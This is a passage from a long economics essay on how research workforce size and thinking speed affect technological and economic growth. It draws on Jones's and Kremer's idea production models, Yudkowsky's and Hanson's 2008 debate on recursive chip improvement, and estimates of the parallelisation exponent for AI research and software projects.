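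Jones's model predicts steady growth from an expanding research workforce. Research effort on chips grew by nearly 7 percent a year, so by his formula λ/(1−φ) must be about 5 for chips, compared with about a third for the economy as a whole. If that is right, a one-time doubling of chip researchers would not have changed the long-run growth rate, but it would eventually have made chips more than 30 times as dense as they would otherwise have been. The benefit of extra researchers therefore depends heavily on their field.

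A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why Bloom and colleagues used constant percentage growth per researcher as the benchmark. If each plant breeder adds the same number of bushels per acre every year, percentage growth per breeder falls as yields rise, even though the breeders are as good as ever. This is a fair objection to saying that ideas are getting "harder" to find, but doubling times depend on percentage growth.

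Another objection is that Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth. If breeders developed better seeds but farmers did not buy them, yields would stagnate and the breeders would look unproductive. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counted patents instead, using 45 years of data on US firms. It found that patents per unit of research input had risen, but firms' average growth had declined after accounting for growth in their patents.

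In a 2025 version of the study, which Asterisk describes, the average firm's number of patents per dollar of research had risen by 50 percent since 1977. The figure varies too much to be sure it rose, but a steep fall looks unlikely. The study counts a patent as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, and the number of these per dollar of research had tripled. But the stock market value of the average patent had fallen. Asterisk attributes this to markets rewarding innovative firms less than they used to, though the typical patent may also contain a smaller advance than before.

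A large increase in research effort did not raise the growth rate, and the reason affects what extra researchers would achieve. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if the only problem is that each researcher contributes less, adding more researchers would solve it. If the obstacle is getting inventions from the laboratory to the market, adding researchers may mainly produce patents.

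### One model for both periods

Jones's equation can produce acceleration in the distant past and steady growth today, because something different determined N in each period. In Malthus's world, better technology led to more people, and N^γ grew as fast as A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

growth rate of N ∝ N^(λ − γ(1−φ)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Growth accelerates if the power is above 0. Kremer found values that suit both periods, λ = 1.2 and φ = 0.4. If land's share is one third, the power is exactly 1, as in his simple model. With population growth of 1 percent a year that no longer depends on technology, the same values give steady technological growth of 2 percent.

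Jones's later values for the American economy, λ = 1 and φ = −2, fit the past less easily. If land's share is one third, the power is 0, and the model predicts that the ancient population grew at a constant rate. Garfinkel similarly warns that the model may no longer predict acceleration with parameters estimated from newer data. But Kremer considers one third a high figure for land's share. In a version of the model that includes capital and sets land's share at a tenth, the power is 0.7 and growth accelerates.

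Kremer's fuller model also explains why the acceleration ended. Human populations can grow only so fast, so once technology improved faster than population could keep up, income per person rose. At low incomes, rising income leads to more surviving children, but at higher incomes families get smaller, because parents' time is worth more and they spend more on each child's education. This demographic transition ended the feedback loop in which new ideas supported more people, who then produced more ideas.

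Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) say in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that the model's ability to account for both periods counts in its favour, but they accept that the ancient data are open to dispute. If the model is right, acceleration depends on whether the number of minds rises with output, which could happen again with digital minds.

### Thinking speed hardly changed

Kremer's series runs from 125,000 people to 5.3 billion, a range of more than 40,000-fold. Over the same period, the speed of human thought stayed close to 1. To see what this means for the evidence, add speed to Jones's equation:

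growth rate of A = θ × N^λ × s^σ / A^(1−φ),

where σ measures how strongly progress responds to speed. When s is 1, s^σ is also 1, whatever the value of σ. A historian with perfect data on population and technology could estimate λ and φ but would learn nothing about σ. It may equal λ, which would make doubling the speed of every researcher worth exactly as much as doubling their number, or it may be higher or lower.

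## What happens to growth when workers, or the whole economy, run faster?

History gives no value for σ, so we have to work out the effect of speed from growth models. The effect depends on what else speeds up. If workers think faster but nothing else does, the effect on output is much the same as hiring more of them. If everything speeds up, the economy goes through the same history in less time, and its doubling time shrinks in proportion.

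### Faster workers in an otherwise unchanged economy

With speed included, Solow's production function becomes

Y = A × K^α × (N × s)^(1−α).

Population N and speed s appear only as a product, so doubling speed raises total output as much as doubling the population. In the earlier example, where the capital share is one third and population and technology each grow by 1 percent a year, output rises 1.59-fold at once and eventually reaches twice what it would otherwise have been. The economy then doubles every 28 years, as it did before.

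Doubling the number of workers at first lowers output per worker by 21 percent, whereas doubling their speed raises it by 59 percent. The fast workers may not feel richer, though. Each at first produces 21 percent less per subjective year than before, because they have half as much machinery for each subjective hour of work. Growth also feels slower to them, since 28 calendar years are 56 subjective years.

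N and s are interchangeable only in work whose pace depends on how fast the worker thinks. Two bus drivers can drive two buses, but one driver who thinks twice as fast can still drive only one bus, and the trip takes just as long.

If speed keeps rising instead of doubling once, growth does change. When s grows at a rate q, the long-run growth rate becomes

g = n + q + x/(1−α),

so rising speed adds to growth just as a rising population does. If speed doubled every 18 months, q would be about 46 percent a year and the economy would double roughly every 17 months. That is extremely fast, but the doubling time would stay at 17 months and not keep shrinking.

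### When everything speeds up

Now suppose that thinking, production, building, wear and tear, learning and the raising of new workers all go k times as fast. (From here on, k is the speed-up and not capital per worker.) The order of events does not change, but what used to take k years takes one. If the capital stock used to follow K(t), it now follows K(kt), which grows k times as fast. The same holds for population and technology, so in Solow's model

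g = kn + kx/(1−α) = k × (n + x/(1−α)).

If the whole economy runs twice as fast (k = 2), growth rises from 2.5 to 5 percent and the doubling time falls from 28 years to 14. This halving holds in every growth model, because speeding up the whole economy amounts to using a different unit of time. An economy that grows by 2.5 percent in one year grows by about 5 percent in two, and it now does two years of activity in one. Yudkowsky doubted that a larger population would produce the same halving.

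| | Twice as many workers | Workers twice as fast | Everything twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate change in output | 1.59 times | 1.59 times | 2 times |
| Eventual output, compared with no change | 2 times | 2 times | The gap keeps widening |
| Long-run growth per calendar year | 2.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Calendar years per doubling | 28 | 28 | 14 |
| Subjective years per doubling | 28 | 56 | 28 |

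Faster production alone does not give the result in the last column. If workers and machines both run at double speed while n and x stay at 1 percent, output doubles at once and ends up 2.8 times as high, but long-run growth is still 2.5 percent. Doubling only the rate of population growth raises long-run growth to 3.5 percent, and doubling only the rate of technical progress raises it to 4 percent. Long-run growth reaches 5 percent only if both rates double.

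In Jones's model, technical progress depends on population growth, n. If researchers and their laboratories run twice as fast, technology at first improves twice as fast, but in the long run its growth rate returns to λn/(1−φ) unless n also rises. When everything that research depends on speeds up by a factor of s, one calendar year contains s years of ordinary research, so σ is 1 in this case, even if λ is lower.

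In *When Is "Soon"?*, Hanson describes this kind of change as speeding up civilization's clock. He was answering the philosopher David Chalmers, who feared that humans would have little to offer far more capable machines. Hanson imagines descendants who gradually live faster lives, with faster growth and shorter gaps between generations, until 300 years bring as much change as the last 100,000 did. He thinks they could manage conflicts between generations as their ancestors did, because "similar events would happen, but just compressed closer in time". He adds that relative speeds matter most. For example, a patient might not mind a cancer that develops ten times as fast if everything else happens a hundred times as fast.

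### Researchers who run on their own chips

In these examples the speed-up comes from outside the economy. Yudkowsky's post *Sustained Strong Recursion* (5 December 2008) is about an economy that makes the hardware its own people run on.

The post opens with a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. He buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, spends the $500 too, and believes he has discovered compound interest. But his income has gone up only once, to $100,500, and will stay there. To get exponential growth, he would have to reinvest the payments, then the payments on those investments, and so on. Yudkowsky tests for this kind of feedback by imagining that $10,000 falls from the sky. The windfall raises the man's later income if he habitually invests half of any money he finds, but it makes no long-term difference if he buys $100 of bonds every year regardless.

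Yudkowsky applies the same test to Intel, whose engineers use computers to design better computers. He guessed that the next doubling of computing power would take 19 months instead of 18 if the engineers had to use machines from 1998, and 17 months if they had sealed machines from 2018. Their brains would run at the same speed in both cases. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together, at a small cost compared with its income.

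He then supposes that the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design, along with everyone else on the planet. In the human world, with time measured in suitable units, chip speed follows

s = e^t.

Yudkowsky assumes that what drives this progress is the time researchers spend thinking and experimenting, not the passing of calendar years. If y is the subjective time that has gone by, then s = e^y. But researchers who run on the chips live through subjective time at the rate s, so

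dy/dt = e^y.

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant that depends on the starting point. As t approaches C, y goes to infinity, and so does chip speed, which is 1/(C − t).

Suppose the researchers move to new chips only after each doubling in speed. The first doubling takes 18 months. On the new chips, they do the next 18 months of work in 9 calendar months, the next in 4.5, and so on. These periods add up to 36 months, when the researchers reach infinite speed. If they upgrade continuously, they get there sooner, after 18/ln 2, or about 26 months.

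| Speed | Subjective time since the start | Calendar time, in steps | Calendar time, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 years | 18 months | 13.0 months |
| 4 | 3 years | 27 months | 19.5 months |
| 8 | 4.5 years | 31.5 months | 22.7 months |
| 64 | 9 years | 35.4 months | 25.6 months |
| 1,024 | 15 years | 35.96 months | 25.94 months |

The researchers see chips improve at the usual rate, doubling every year and a half of their own time, while the planets seem to move more and more slowly across the sky.

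Yudkowsky notes that known physics does not allow infinite computation in a finite time, so progress must slow at some point. The method still works for any pattern of progress. If R(y) is the chip speed that researchers reach after y years of work, then dy/dt = R(y), where t is calendar time. He gives the example of ten years of work in which chips do not improve at all. Researchers running at speed 64 would get through those ten years in 57 calendar days.

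Yudkowsky's equivalent of the $10,000 from the sky is to give the researchers chips from six doublings in the future, without the knowledge of how to make them. On these chips the researchers run 64 times as fast, so growth per calendar year is 64 times as high. Learning to build such chips themselves would take them nine years of research as they experience time, or about seven weeks on the calendar.

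Making only the workers 64 times faster would do much less in Solow's economy. Output would rise 16-fold at once and 64-fold eventually, but the long-run growth rate would not change.

### What the model leaves out

Yudkowsky called this scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic", and couldn't say how a whole civilisation would come to be running on its own chips. The model makes minds faster but not smarter, which in his view leaves out the most important part of the problem. People would also use cheap computing to create more researchers or redesign the ones they had. Three days earlier, in the post "Hard Takeoff", he had written that he did not literally expect dy/dt = e^y, but thought it would be odd if Moore's law kept its present form once the improving computers were doing the research.

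He also argued that we cannot tell from past data whether Moore's law depends on calendar time or on research time, because for human researchers a curve that is exponential in calendar time is also exponential in years of thought. He prefers research time because thinking, unlike the mere passage of time, helps to cause progress.

This is a good reason to doubt that chips would improve on the old schedule if the researchers ran a thousand times as fast, but it doesn't show that progress would speed up a thousandfold. In "Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky mentioned a third reading of the same data, in which Moore's law comes from exponentially growing investment in factories and research, with diminishing returns. Bloom and colleagues' finding that research effort on chips rose steeply supports that reading. If progress needed an expanding workforce, the same researchers running faster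 would not keep progress exponential as measured in their own time.

In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, Hanson objected that the model was extremely stark and left out "the usual items in even the simplest standard growth models". He also thought Yudkowsky was using "recursive" to mean both growth that accelerates and a loop in which each improvement helps the next, though many such loops do not accelerate.

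In Solow's model, some output is invested in machines, which then produce more output. With a capital share of one third, each round of this loop adds only a third as much output as the one before, so the gains shrink toward zero.

Hanson's "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", posted the day before Yudkowsky's model, gives historical examples of changes that make further growth easier. A larger population has more people to invent things, cheaper transport allows larger markets and bigger factories, tougher equipment makes more land usable, and cheaper information storage lets businesses study more of what they do. Yet nations have rarely had long stretches of accelerating growth. Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, describes growth from 1950 to 2003 as fairly steady despite enormous technical change.

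Yudkowsky answered that by recursion he meant replacing an equation y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y), which need not produce accelerating growth. For example, a program that optimises its own code gets faster once and then stops improving. The speed of thought stayed the same in Hanson's examples, so they cannot show what happens when it changes. They do show that a feedback loop is not enough to make growth accelerate, and that we need to know how strong the loop is.

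How quickly the researchers running on their own chips speed up depends on how R(y) rises. If each subjective year of work adds the same amount of speed, speed grows exponentially in calendar time, with a fixed doubling time. If each subjective year adds less than the one before, growth is slower than exponential. Speed reaches infinity at a finite date only if the gain per subjective year grows fast enough.

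The earlier estimate of λ/(1−φ) for chips was about 5. If we use that value in the model, with λ equal to 1 and a constant number of researchers, chips improve in proportion to the fifth power of the research done so far. This is slower than an exponential in the long run, but still steep enough for researchers to reach infinite speed. Starting from the same initial pace, they would do so after about 32 months instead of 26. If λ/(1−φ) for chips were one third, as estimated for the economy as a whole, chip speed would rise only with the cube root of the research. After 26 months the researchers would be running 1.7 times as fast as at the start, and their progress per calendar year would be slowing.

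### Hands, factories and experiments

Yudkowsky's result also requires everything else that chip-making depends on to speed up with the researchers. In the post, he explicitly assumes robots with fast hands and sensors, and no physical limits on chips. In his scenario, everyone who buys the chips or pays for the factories runs at the same speed as the researchers. He assumes that designers can use extra processors to make minds faster, since brains do so much in parallel. He says that if hands and sensors were the limiting factor, R should describe progress in those instead.

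The step-by-step version gives a very different result if part of the work can't be sped up. Suppose that each 18-month doubling consists of 12 months of thinking and 6 months of building and testing, and that only the thinking gets faster. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second 12, the third 9 and the fourth 7.5. After 36 months, the researchers are running at four times their starting speed, whereas in the original version their speed would have been infinite. The time per doubling keeps falling toward 6 months but never goes below it, so the pace of progress levels off at three times its initial rate.

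A fixed delay per doubling, even of a single day, keeps speed from ever becoming infinite. But faster researchers may find ways to shorten the delay. If they cut building and testing time by just 10 percent with every doubling, the waits add up to 60 months and the thinking to 24, so speed again becomes infinite after seven years. We therefore need to know both how long the physical steps take now and whether they keep getting shorter.

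Experiments are one such physical step in AI research, and a whole economy has many others. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) warned against expecting the economy to double as quickly as computing power, because other physical processes could eventually become bottlenecks. Computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century, while consumption per person doubled every 35 years. Training people who understood both computers and the work computers were meant to do had not become cheaper nearly as quickly as computing power. Even generating electricity for free would have little effect at first, Hanson says, because most of the price of electricity pays for transporting it.

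So an economy with very fast minds lies between the last two columns of the table. If only thinking speeds up, output rises to a higher level and then grows at its old rate. The more of the other processes speed up too, the closer the economy's doubling time gets to its old value divided by k.

### Do faster minds save less?

Solow simply assumes that people invest a fixed share of output. More detailed models explain how much they save, and in those, adding workers and speeding them up can have different effects even when N × s is the same. The standard savings equation is

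r = ρ + ηg,

where r is the return that people require before they will save, g here is the growth rate of consumption per person, and ρ and η stand for impatience and dislike of uneven consumption, as in Romer's formula. People want compensation for waiting, and more of it if they expect to be richer later anyway. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish describe this equation as the heart of every dynamic model in macroeconomics. With Hanson's figures of 3 percent for impatience, 2 percent for growth and 1 for η, the required return is 5 percent a year.

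Hanson's paper keeps impatience at its human value, and no published growth model appears to adjust it for the speed of thought. What follows is therefore a derivation from the standard equation. Suppose that a mind discounts the future by 3 percent per subjective year, however fast it runs. At speed s, its impatience per calendar year is then 3s percent, and

r = sρ + ηg.

For a mind at speed 10, a machine that pays off after one calendar year means ten years of waiting.

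In a Solow economy, capital earns α × Y/K, and investors add capital until this falls to the return they require, r. In the long run, the invested share of output is therefore α/r times the growth rate of output. The table uses the same economy as before, where output grows by 2.5 percent a year and consumption per person by 1.5 percent. Only the workers speed up, and they own all the capital.

| Speed of workers | Required return per calendar year | Share of output invested | Eventual output, compared with speed 1 |
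|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 19% | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 11% | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 31.5% | 2.6% | 3.8 times |

Ten times as many workers at speed 1 would eventually produce ten times the output, because adding workers does not make them more impatient. Making workers ten times faster gives less than four times the output, because faster workers are more impatient and let the capital stock shrink relative to output. Long-run growth is 2.5 percent in every row, but if research depended on investment, as it does in Romer's model, impatience could also lower the growth rate.

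If everything speeds up by a factor of k, the effect disappears. Capital earns k times as much per calendar year, consumption grows k times as fast, and the required return is also k times as high, so people invest the same share of output as before. Impatience is a problem only when thought speeds up more than the processes that generate investment returns.

Conversely, investments can pay off faster while savers stay human. Hanson argued that even a large change in the time scale of investment need not raise growth by much, because investors race to be the first to start a promising project. They start as soon as it offers the return that savers require, and the race uses up most of the extra profit. His argument assumes that nobody can reserve a project and wait until it is worth more.

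The figures are more extreme for Hanson's ems. On The Jim Rutt Show, he estimated that a typical em would run about 1,000 times as fast as a human, in an economy that doubles every month. An em that discounts the future by 3 percent per subjective year would require a return of 3,000 percent per calendar year, so an investment would have to earn back its cost in about 12 days. An economy that doubles every month grows by about 830 percent a year, continuously compounded. If capital earned no more than that, these ems would rather spend their income than invest it.

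The economy could still grow that fast if someone else did the saving. A month might seem a short wait to humans or slow ems, so they would invest at returns that fast ems turned down. A fund with a fixed investment rule could do the same. Over time, these investors would own most of the capital, and their patience would determine how much the economy invested.

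## Can many researchers do in one year what a few do in many years?

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred researchers do in a hundred years. Both groups put in 10,000 researcher-years, so a model with a single quantity of labour treats them as equal. Yudkowsky objected that science proceeds in generations, each of which picks out the best ideas of the last and builds on them. Extra people only improve the best ideas within a generation, so getting through more generations takes extra time.

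A hundred researchers working for a century can make far more progress than 10,000 working for one year, even though both groups put in the same number of researcher-years. Suppose each researcher has one idea a year, the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and only the best idea of each year counts. The best of 100 ideas is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9 above it. If technology advances each year by one point per standard deviation, the smaller group gains about 250 points over the century, while the larger group gains about 3.9 in its single year. Real research wastes fewer ideas than this example does, because a field can use many good ideas at once.

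### Why extra researchers add less than their share

Some steps in research cannot begin until earlier ones have finished. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, as Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He calls the capacity for events to happen one after another "serial causal depth". He also points out that Intel spent only about 17 percent of its sales revenue on research, yet had not hired twice as many researchers to bring out new chips twice as fast. He infers that Intel expected its most valuable discoveries to depend on others it had yet to make. This is weak evidence, because Intel may have been waiting for discoveries made outside the company, as Carl Shulman suggested after reading a draft, and getting chips out sooner may not have been worth the cost.

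Researchers also duplicate one another's work. Imagine a field with 1,000 promising approaches, where each researcher picks one at random and spends a year on it. A hundred researchers try about 95 different approaches, a thousand try about 632, and ten thousand try practically all of them. So a hundred times as many researchers try only about ten times as many approaches. A hundred researchers working 100 times as fast could try practically all of them in little more than a tenth of a year, because after each round they can see what has failed and choose something new. Sometimes two people announce the same discovery, but *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) notes that such cases understate the duplication. A team that gives up when a rival publishes first isn't counted.

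People who work together have to tell each other what they know, and speech is slow. Yudkowsky's example is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. No player who analysed a position could give a hundred others the same understanding of it. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which makes the example much weaker.

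A growing field also runs out of its best candidates. Suppose the most able people enter first and the output of the k-th best researcher is proportional to 1/√k, so the ten-thousandth produces a hundredth as much as the best. Total output then rises with the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many researchers produce ten times as much.

Digital minds would reduce some of these losses. An employer could copy its best researcher instead of hiring a worse one, so average talent would not fall as the workforce grew. Copies might also exchange internal states directly instead of talking. Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that this could bring a three- to tenfold gain. But copies have the same blind spots. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*,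 quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr.

### Number and speed in the idea production function

Speeding up an existing group of researchers causes none of these losses. The group finishes each step sooner and holds the same meetings in less time, and its members are as able and as varied as before. If laboratories and experiments speed up with them, σ is 1, and Jones's equation becomes

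dA/dt = θ × s × N^λ × A^φ.

Doubling researchers' speed, s, doubles the progress made in a calendar year. Doubling their number, N, multiplies it by 2^λ, or about 1.41 if λ is 0.5. The two doublings therefore have the same effect only if λ equals 1, whereas in Solow's production function they always do, because it contains only the product N × s.

Yudkowsky's comparison follows directly. When N and s are constant, the equation can be rearranged so that everything about technology is on one side:

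A^(−φ) dA = θ × s × N^λ dt.

The level technology reaches from a given start therefore depends on s × N^λ × t, where t is the number of calendar years, whatever the value of φ. This product is s × 100^λ × 100 for a hundred researchers over a hundred years, and s × 10,000^λ for ten thousand researchers over one year. For the same s, the two are equal if λ is 1, and the smaller group gets further if λ is less than 1.

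| λ | What 10,000 researchers do in one year would take 100 researchers | Researchers needed to do a century's work by 100 researchers in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | 10,000 |
| 0.75 | 32 years | 46,000 |
| 0.6 | 16 years | 215,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 years | 1 million |
| 0.4 | 6 years | 10 million |
| 0.2 | 2.5 years | 1 trillion |

The original hundred researchers could also do a century's work in one year by running at speed 100, whatever the value of λ.

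Dividing the equation by A, as before, gives the effect on long-run growth. The top of the fraction is now s × N^λ. If speed grows at a rate g_s and the number of researchers at a rate n, the top grows at g_s + λn instead of λn, so

long-run growth rate of A = (λn + g_s) / (1−φ).

For example, let λ be 0.5 and 1−φ be 1.5, which keeps λ/(1−φ) at the one third estimated for the American economy. Adding researchers then has the same long-run effects as in the earlier example. If their number grows by 1 percent a year, technology grows by 0.33 percent a year, and a one-off doubling of their number eventually raises technology by 26 percent. Increasing their speed has a larger effect. If speed grows by 1 percent a year while the number of researchers stays constant, technology grows by 0.67 percent a year, and a one-off doubling of speed eventually raises technology by 59 percent.

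All this assumes that the whole research process speeds up, which is more plausible in some fields than in others. Yudkowsky observes that most laboratories close at night, so their instruments cannot be holding them back. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators, and if they thought twice as fast, they would mostly spend the time they saved waiting for these instruments. In such fields σ is below 1. If it were below λ, adding researchers would do more for progress than speeding them up.

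Small differences in λ make a large difference to forecasts about AI. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, one company is running 330,000 copies of an AI researcher at 57 times human speed in October 2027. Multiplying copies by speed gives nearly 1.6 million researcher-years of work in a month, which would take a hundred human researchers about 16,000 years. If λ is 0.5, they could match that month's progress in about 270 years, and if λ is 0.4, in about 120 years.

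### Can one value of λ fit every size of team?

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, tested a proposed λ of 0.4 for AI research by converting numbers of researchers into speed. N researchers make as much progress as M researchers working (N/M)^λ times as fast. If λ is 0.4, a company with 1,000 researchers of average skill makes as much progress as one with 100 such researchers working 2.5 times as fast, which Greenblatt found fairly reasonable. But the same formula implies that the 1,000 researchers make only as much progress as one average researcher working at 16 times human speed, which he found hard to believe. With a λ of 0.2, which some people had also suggested, one researcher at four times human speed would match the 1,000.

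Both comparisons use the same exponent, so if one is plausible and the other is not, λ must change with the size of the team. Suppose λ is 0.8 up to 100 researchers and 0.4 from 100 to 1,000. The first 100 researchers then make as much progress as one researcher at speed 40. Increasing their number to 1,000 still multiplies progress by 2.5, as before, so a single researcher would need to run at speed 100 to match them, which is easier to believe than speed 16.

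Greenblatt's median estimate of λ was about 0.55 in the range that matters for AI companies. An estimate based on teams of hundreds or thousands may be badly wrong for millions of digital minds, because most of the easily divided work might already have been done. Philip Trammell, writing for Epoch AI, expects that a given state of technology can use only so much parallel effort, in which case λ would eventually fall to zero.

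### Estimates of λ

Economists usually estimate λ by comparing research effort with progress across countries, industries or years, controlling for existing knowledge. Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined the results of many such studies in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*. The average estimate was only about 0.2, which would mean that doubling research effort raises progress by about 15 percent. They found some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher when economists measured effort by labour, and lower when the sample contained only rich countries.

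An average like this does not isolate the loss from working in parallel. If a government doubles its research budget and scientists' pay rises, the money buys less than twice as much research, and the estimated λ falls even if researchers don't get in each other's way. The same happens if laboratories hire more people without buying more equipment. Counting researchers instead of spending avoids the problem with pay, but if equipment increases along with staff, the estimate attributes the equipment's contribution to the staff.

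Growth rates alone cannot identify λ, because when research expands steadily, we can infer only the ratio λ/(1−φ) from them. A ratio of one third, for example, fits both λ = 1 with φ = −2 and λ = 0.5 with φ = −0.5. In *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2000), Charles Jones and John Williams therefore assumed several values of λ, from about 0.5 to 1, in a growth model and used American growth to work out the φ for each. They measured research by total spending, so their model counts equipment as part of research effort, not as a separate constraint.

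Forecasters of AI progress mostly choose this exponent by judgement. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff used 0.7. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 and say they know of no good evidence for the number. They model the effect of scarce computing power separately, by raising all research labour to the power 0.5. Their paper considers an AI system that replaces each human researcher with 30 copies, each running 30 times as fast.

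| | Progress if computing is no constraint | Progress with the computers for experiments held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times as many researchers | 7.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 30 times the speed | 30 times | 5.5 times |

With computing held fixed, the exponent on the number of researchers is 0.6 times 0.5, or 0.3. Anyone who recorded only headcount and progress would therefore report a λ of 0.3. That is 0.7 below 1, but 0.3 of the gap comes from holding computing fixed. Greenblatt suspected that the λ of 0.4 he was disputing had been lowered in this way.

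The choice between more researchers and faster ones depends on the ratio of the exponent on number to the exponent on speed. In this model, the shortage of computing halves both exponents, so the ratio stays at 0.6. In either column, matching a doubling of speed takes 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2, times as many researchers.

### Software projects

Software companies have often tried to finish projects sooner by adding people. Frederick Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s and drew on that experience in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), which states what is now called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Newcomers need training from people who would otherwise be writing code, and somebody has to divide the work again. Communication also grows faster than the team, because N people form N(N−1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten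 people and 4,950 for a hundred.

Suppose that keeping in touch with each colleague takes 1 percent of a worker's week. Ten people then do the work of 9.1 people who never have to talk, and fifty do the work of 25.5. A hundred people spend 99 percent of their time communicating and get as much done as one. Managers avoid this by splitting people into teams that rarely need to talk to each other, so communication doesn't limit the size of a company, but not every task can be split. Working faster doesn't add colleagues to keep in touch with. Fifty people at double speed do the work of 51, because their conversations also go twice as fast.

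Lawrence Putnam, who studied projects at the US Army's computer centres, proposed a formula in 1978 that puts a price on haste:

size of program = C × (effort)^(1/3) × (time)^(4/3),

where C measures how productive the organisation is and effort is in person-years. To deliver the same program in half the time, a company needs 16 times the effort, and since it has only half as long to use it, 32 times the staff. Doubling everybody's speed would also halve the time. A doubling of speed is therefore worth 32 times the people, which is what a λ of 0.2 implies in the idea production function.

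In Barry Boehm's COCOMO model (1981), based on 63 projects, finishing in three quarters of the normal time takes about 23 percent more effort than normal, while in Putnam's formula it takes more than three times the normal effort. Boehm's figure implies a team 64 percent larger, equivalent to a λ of about 0.6. Boehm considered it practically impossible to finish any faster, however many people joined the project, so in this model too λ is moderate up to a point and falls to zero beyond it.

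These models probably exaggerate the loss for science as a whole, because they describe the delivery of one program, while a research field can pursue thousands of projects at once. Digital minds would also avoid part of Brooks's law, because a copy of someone who already knows the project needs no training. It would still have to learn what the other copies have done since it was made.

### Large scientific fields

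Yudkowsky thinks that human science "scales ludicrously poorly with increased numbers of scientists". His evidence is that progress did not seem much faster between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though there were far more scientists. He admits that he knows most fields only from a distance. This record also fits Jones's explanation, in which extra scientists are useful but face harder problems, so it is not enough by itself to show that λ is low.

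A better test compares fields of different sizes. Johan Chu and James Evans did this with about 90 million papers in 241 subjects in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021). When a field published more papers in a year, citations became more concentrated on papers that were already famous, and new papers were less likely to become famous. Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face too many new papers fall back on well-known ones. If so, readers' attention limits a field's progress, and faster scientists would have an advantage over more numerous ones because they would also read faster.

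Yudkowsky also mentions Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins when its opponents die. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) that after an eminent life scientist died early, researchers who had never worked with that scientist published about 8 percent more in the field. Hiring more scientists would not make an old guard leave sooner, but if all scientists' careers ran ten times as fast, the wait would be a tenth as long.

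Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a related problem in AI alignment research. People with the vision to lead a research programme tend to start their own, so their efforts do not "stack". Soares guesses that collaborators and support staff might double one leader's pace. But if every approach needed 30 years of work, a new leader with a new approach would not make the first success come sooner.

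How much extra leaders help depends on how much their approaches vary in the time they take to succeed. If the approaches take 30 years on average, with a standard deviation of 5, the quickest of 100 succeeds after about 17 years and the quickest of 10,000 after about 11. Doubling the speed of the original hundred leaders would help more than having a hundred times as many, because it would cut the wait to about 9 years. If success is instead a matter of luck, equally likely in any year however long a leader has been working, then with a hundred times as many leaders the first success comes a hundred times as soon on average, and λ is 1.

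Sudden migrations of scientists come closest to an experiment on the number of researchers, since they change that number before the stock of knowledge can change much. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States. George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians in the newcomers' specialities published less, and moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for this loss but did not greatly increase the total. A fixed number of university posts could explain this, even if there were enough ideas for everyone to work on.

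An earlier migration had the opposite result. Petra Moser and colleagues (2014) found that American patenting rose by 31 percent in the fields of Jewish chemists who fled from Nazi Germany to the United States. The increase came mainly from new inventors who entered those fields. Neither case gives a precise λ, but together they suggest that extra researchers contribute more when a field has room to expand and they bring knowledge it lacks.

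### When number does as well as speed

Much technical progress comes from making things, not from research. In 1936, the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. As a formula,

cost per unit = c × X^(−0.32),

where X is the number of units made so far and c is the cost of the first. Kenneth Arrow built a growth model on the same idea in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). If workers have enough equipment and materials, X rises at a rate proportional to N × s. Twice as many workers reach any given X in half the time, as do workers who are twice as fast, so the two are interchangeable.

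During the Second World War, American shipyards built about 2,700 cargo vessels of one standard design, the Liberty ship, many of them at the same time. The time to build one fell from about 230 days to about 40. Experience explains only part of this gain, because the yards also got new equipment, but building in many yards at once did not prevent rapid improvement. Many yards working at once can match a few working for longer only if they share what they learn. Otherwise, each yard learns only from its own ships.

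Specialisation can even raise λ above 1. Adam Smith described a workshop where ten men divided up the work of making pins and produced 48,000 a day, though he doubted that any of them could have made twenty a day alone. In research, one person may know the chemistry of a battery and another how to manufacture it. Kremer estimated λ at 1.2 from the long history of world population, but his estimate treats everyone as a potential inventor rather than counting professional researchers.

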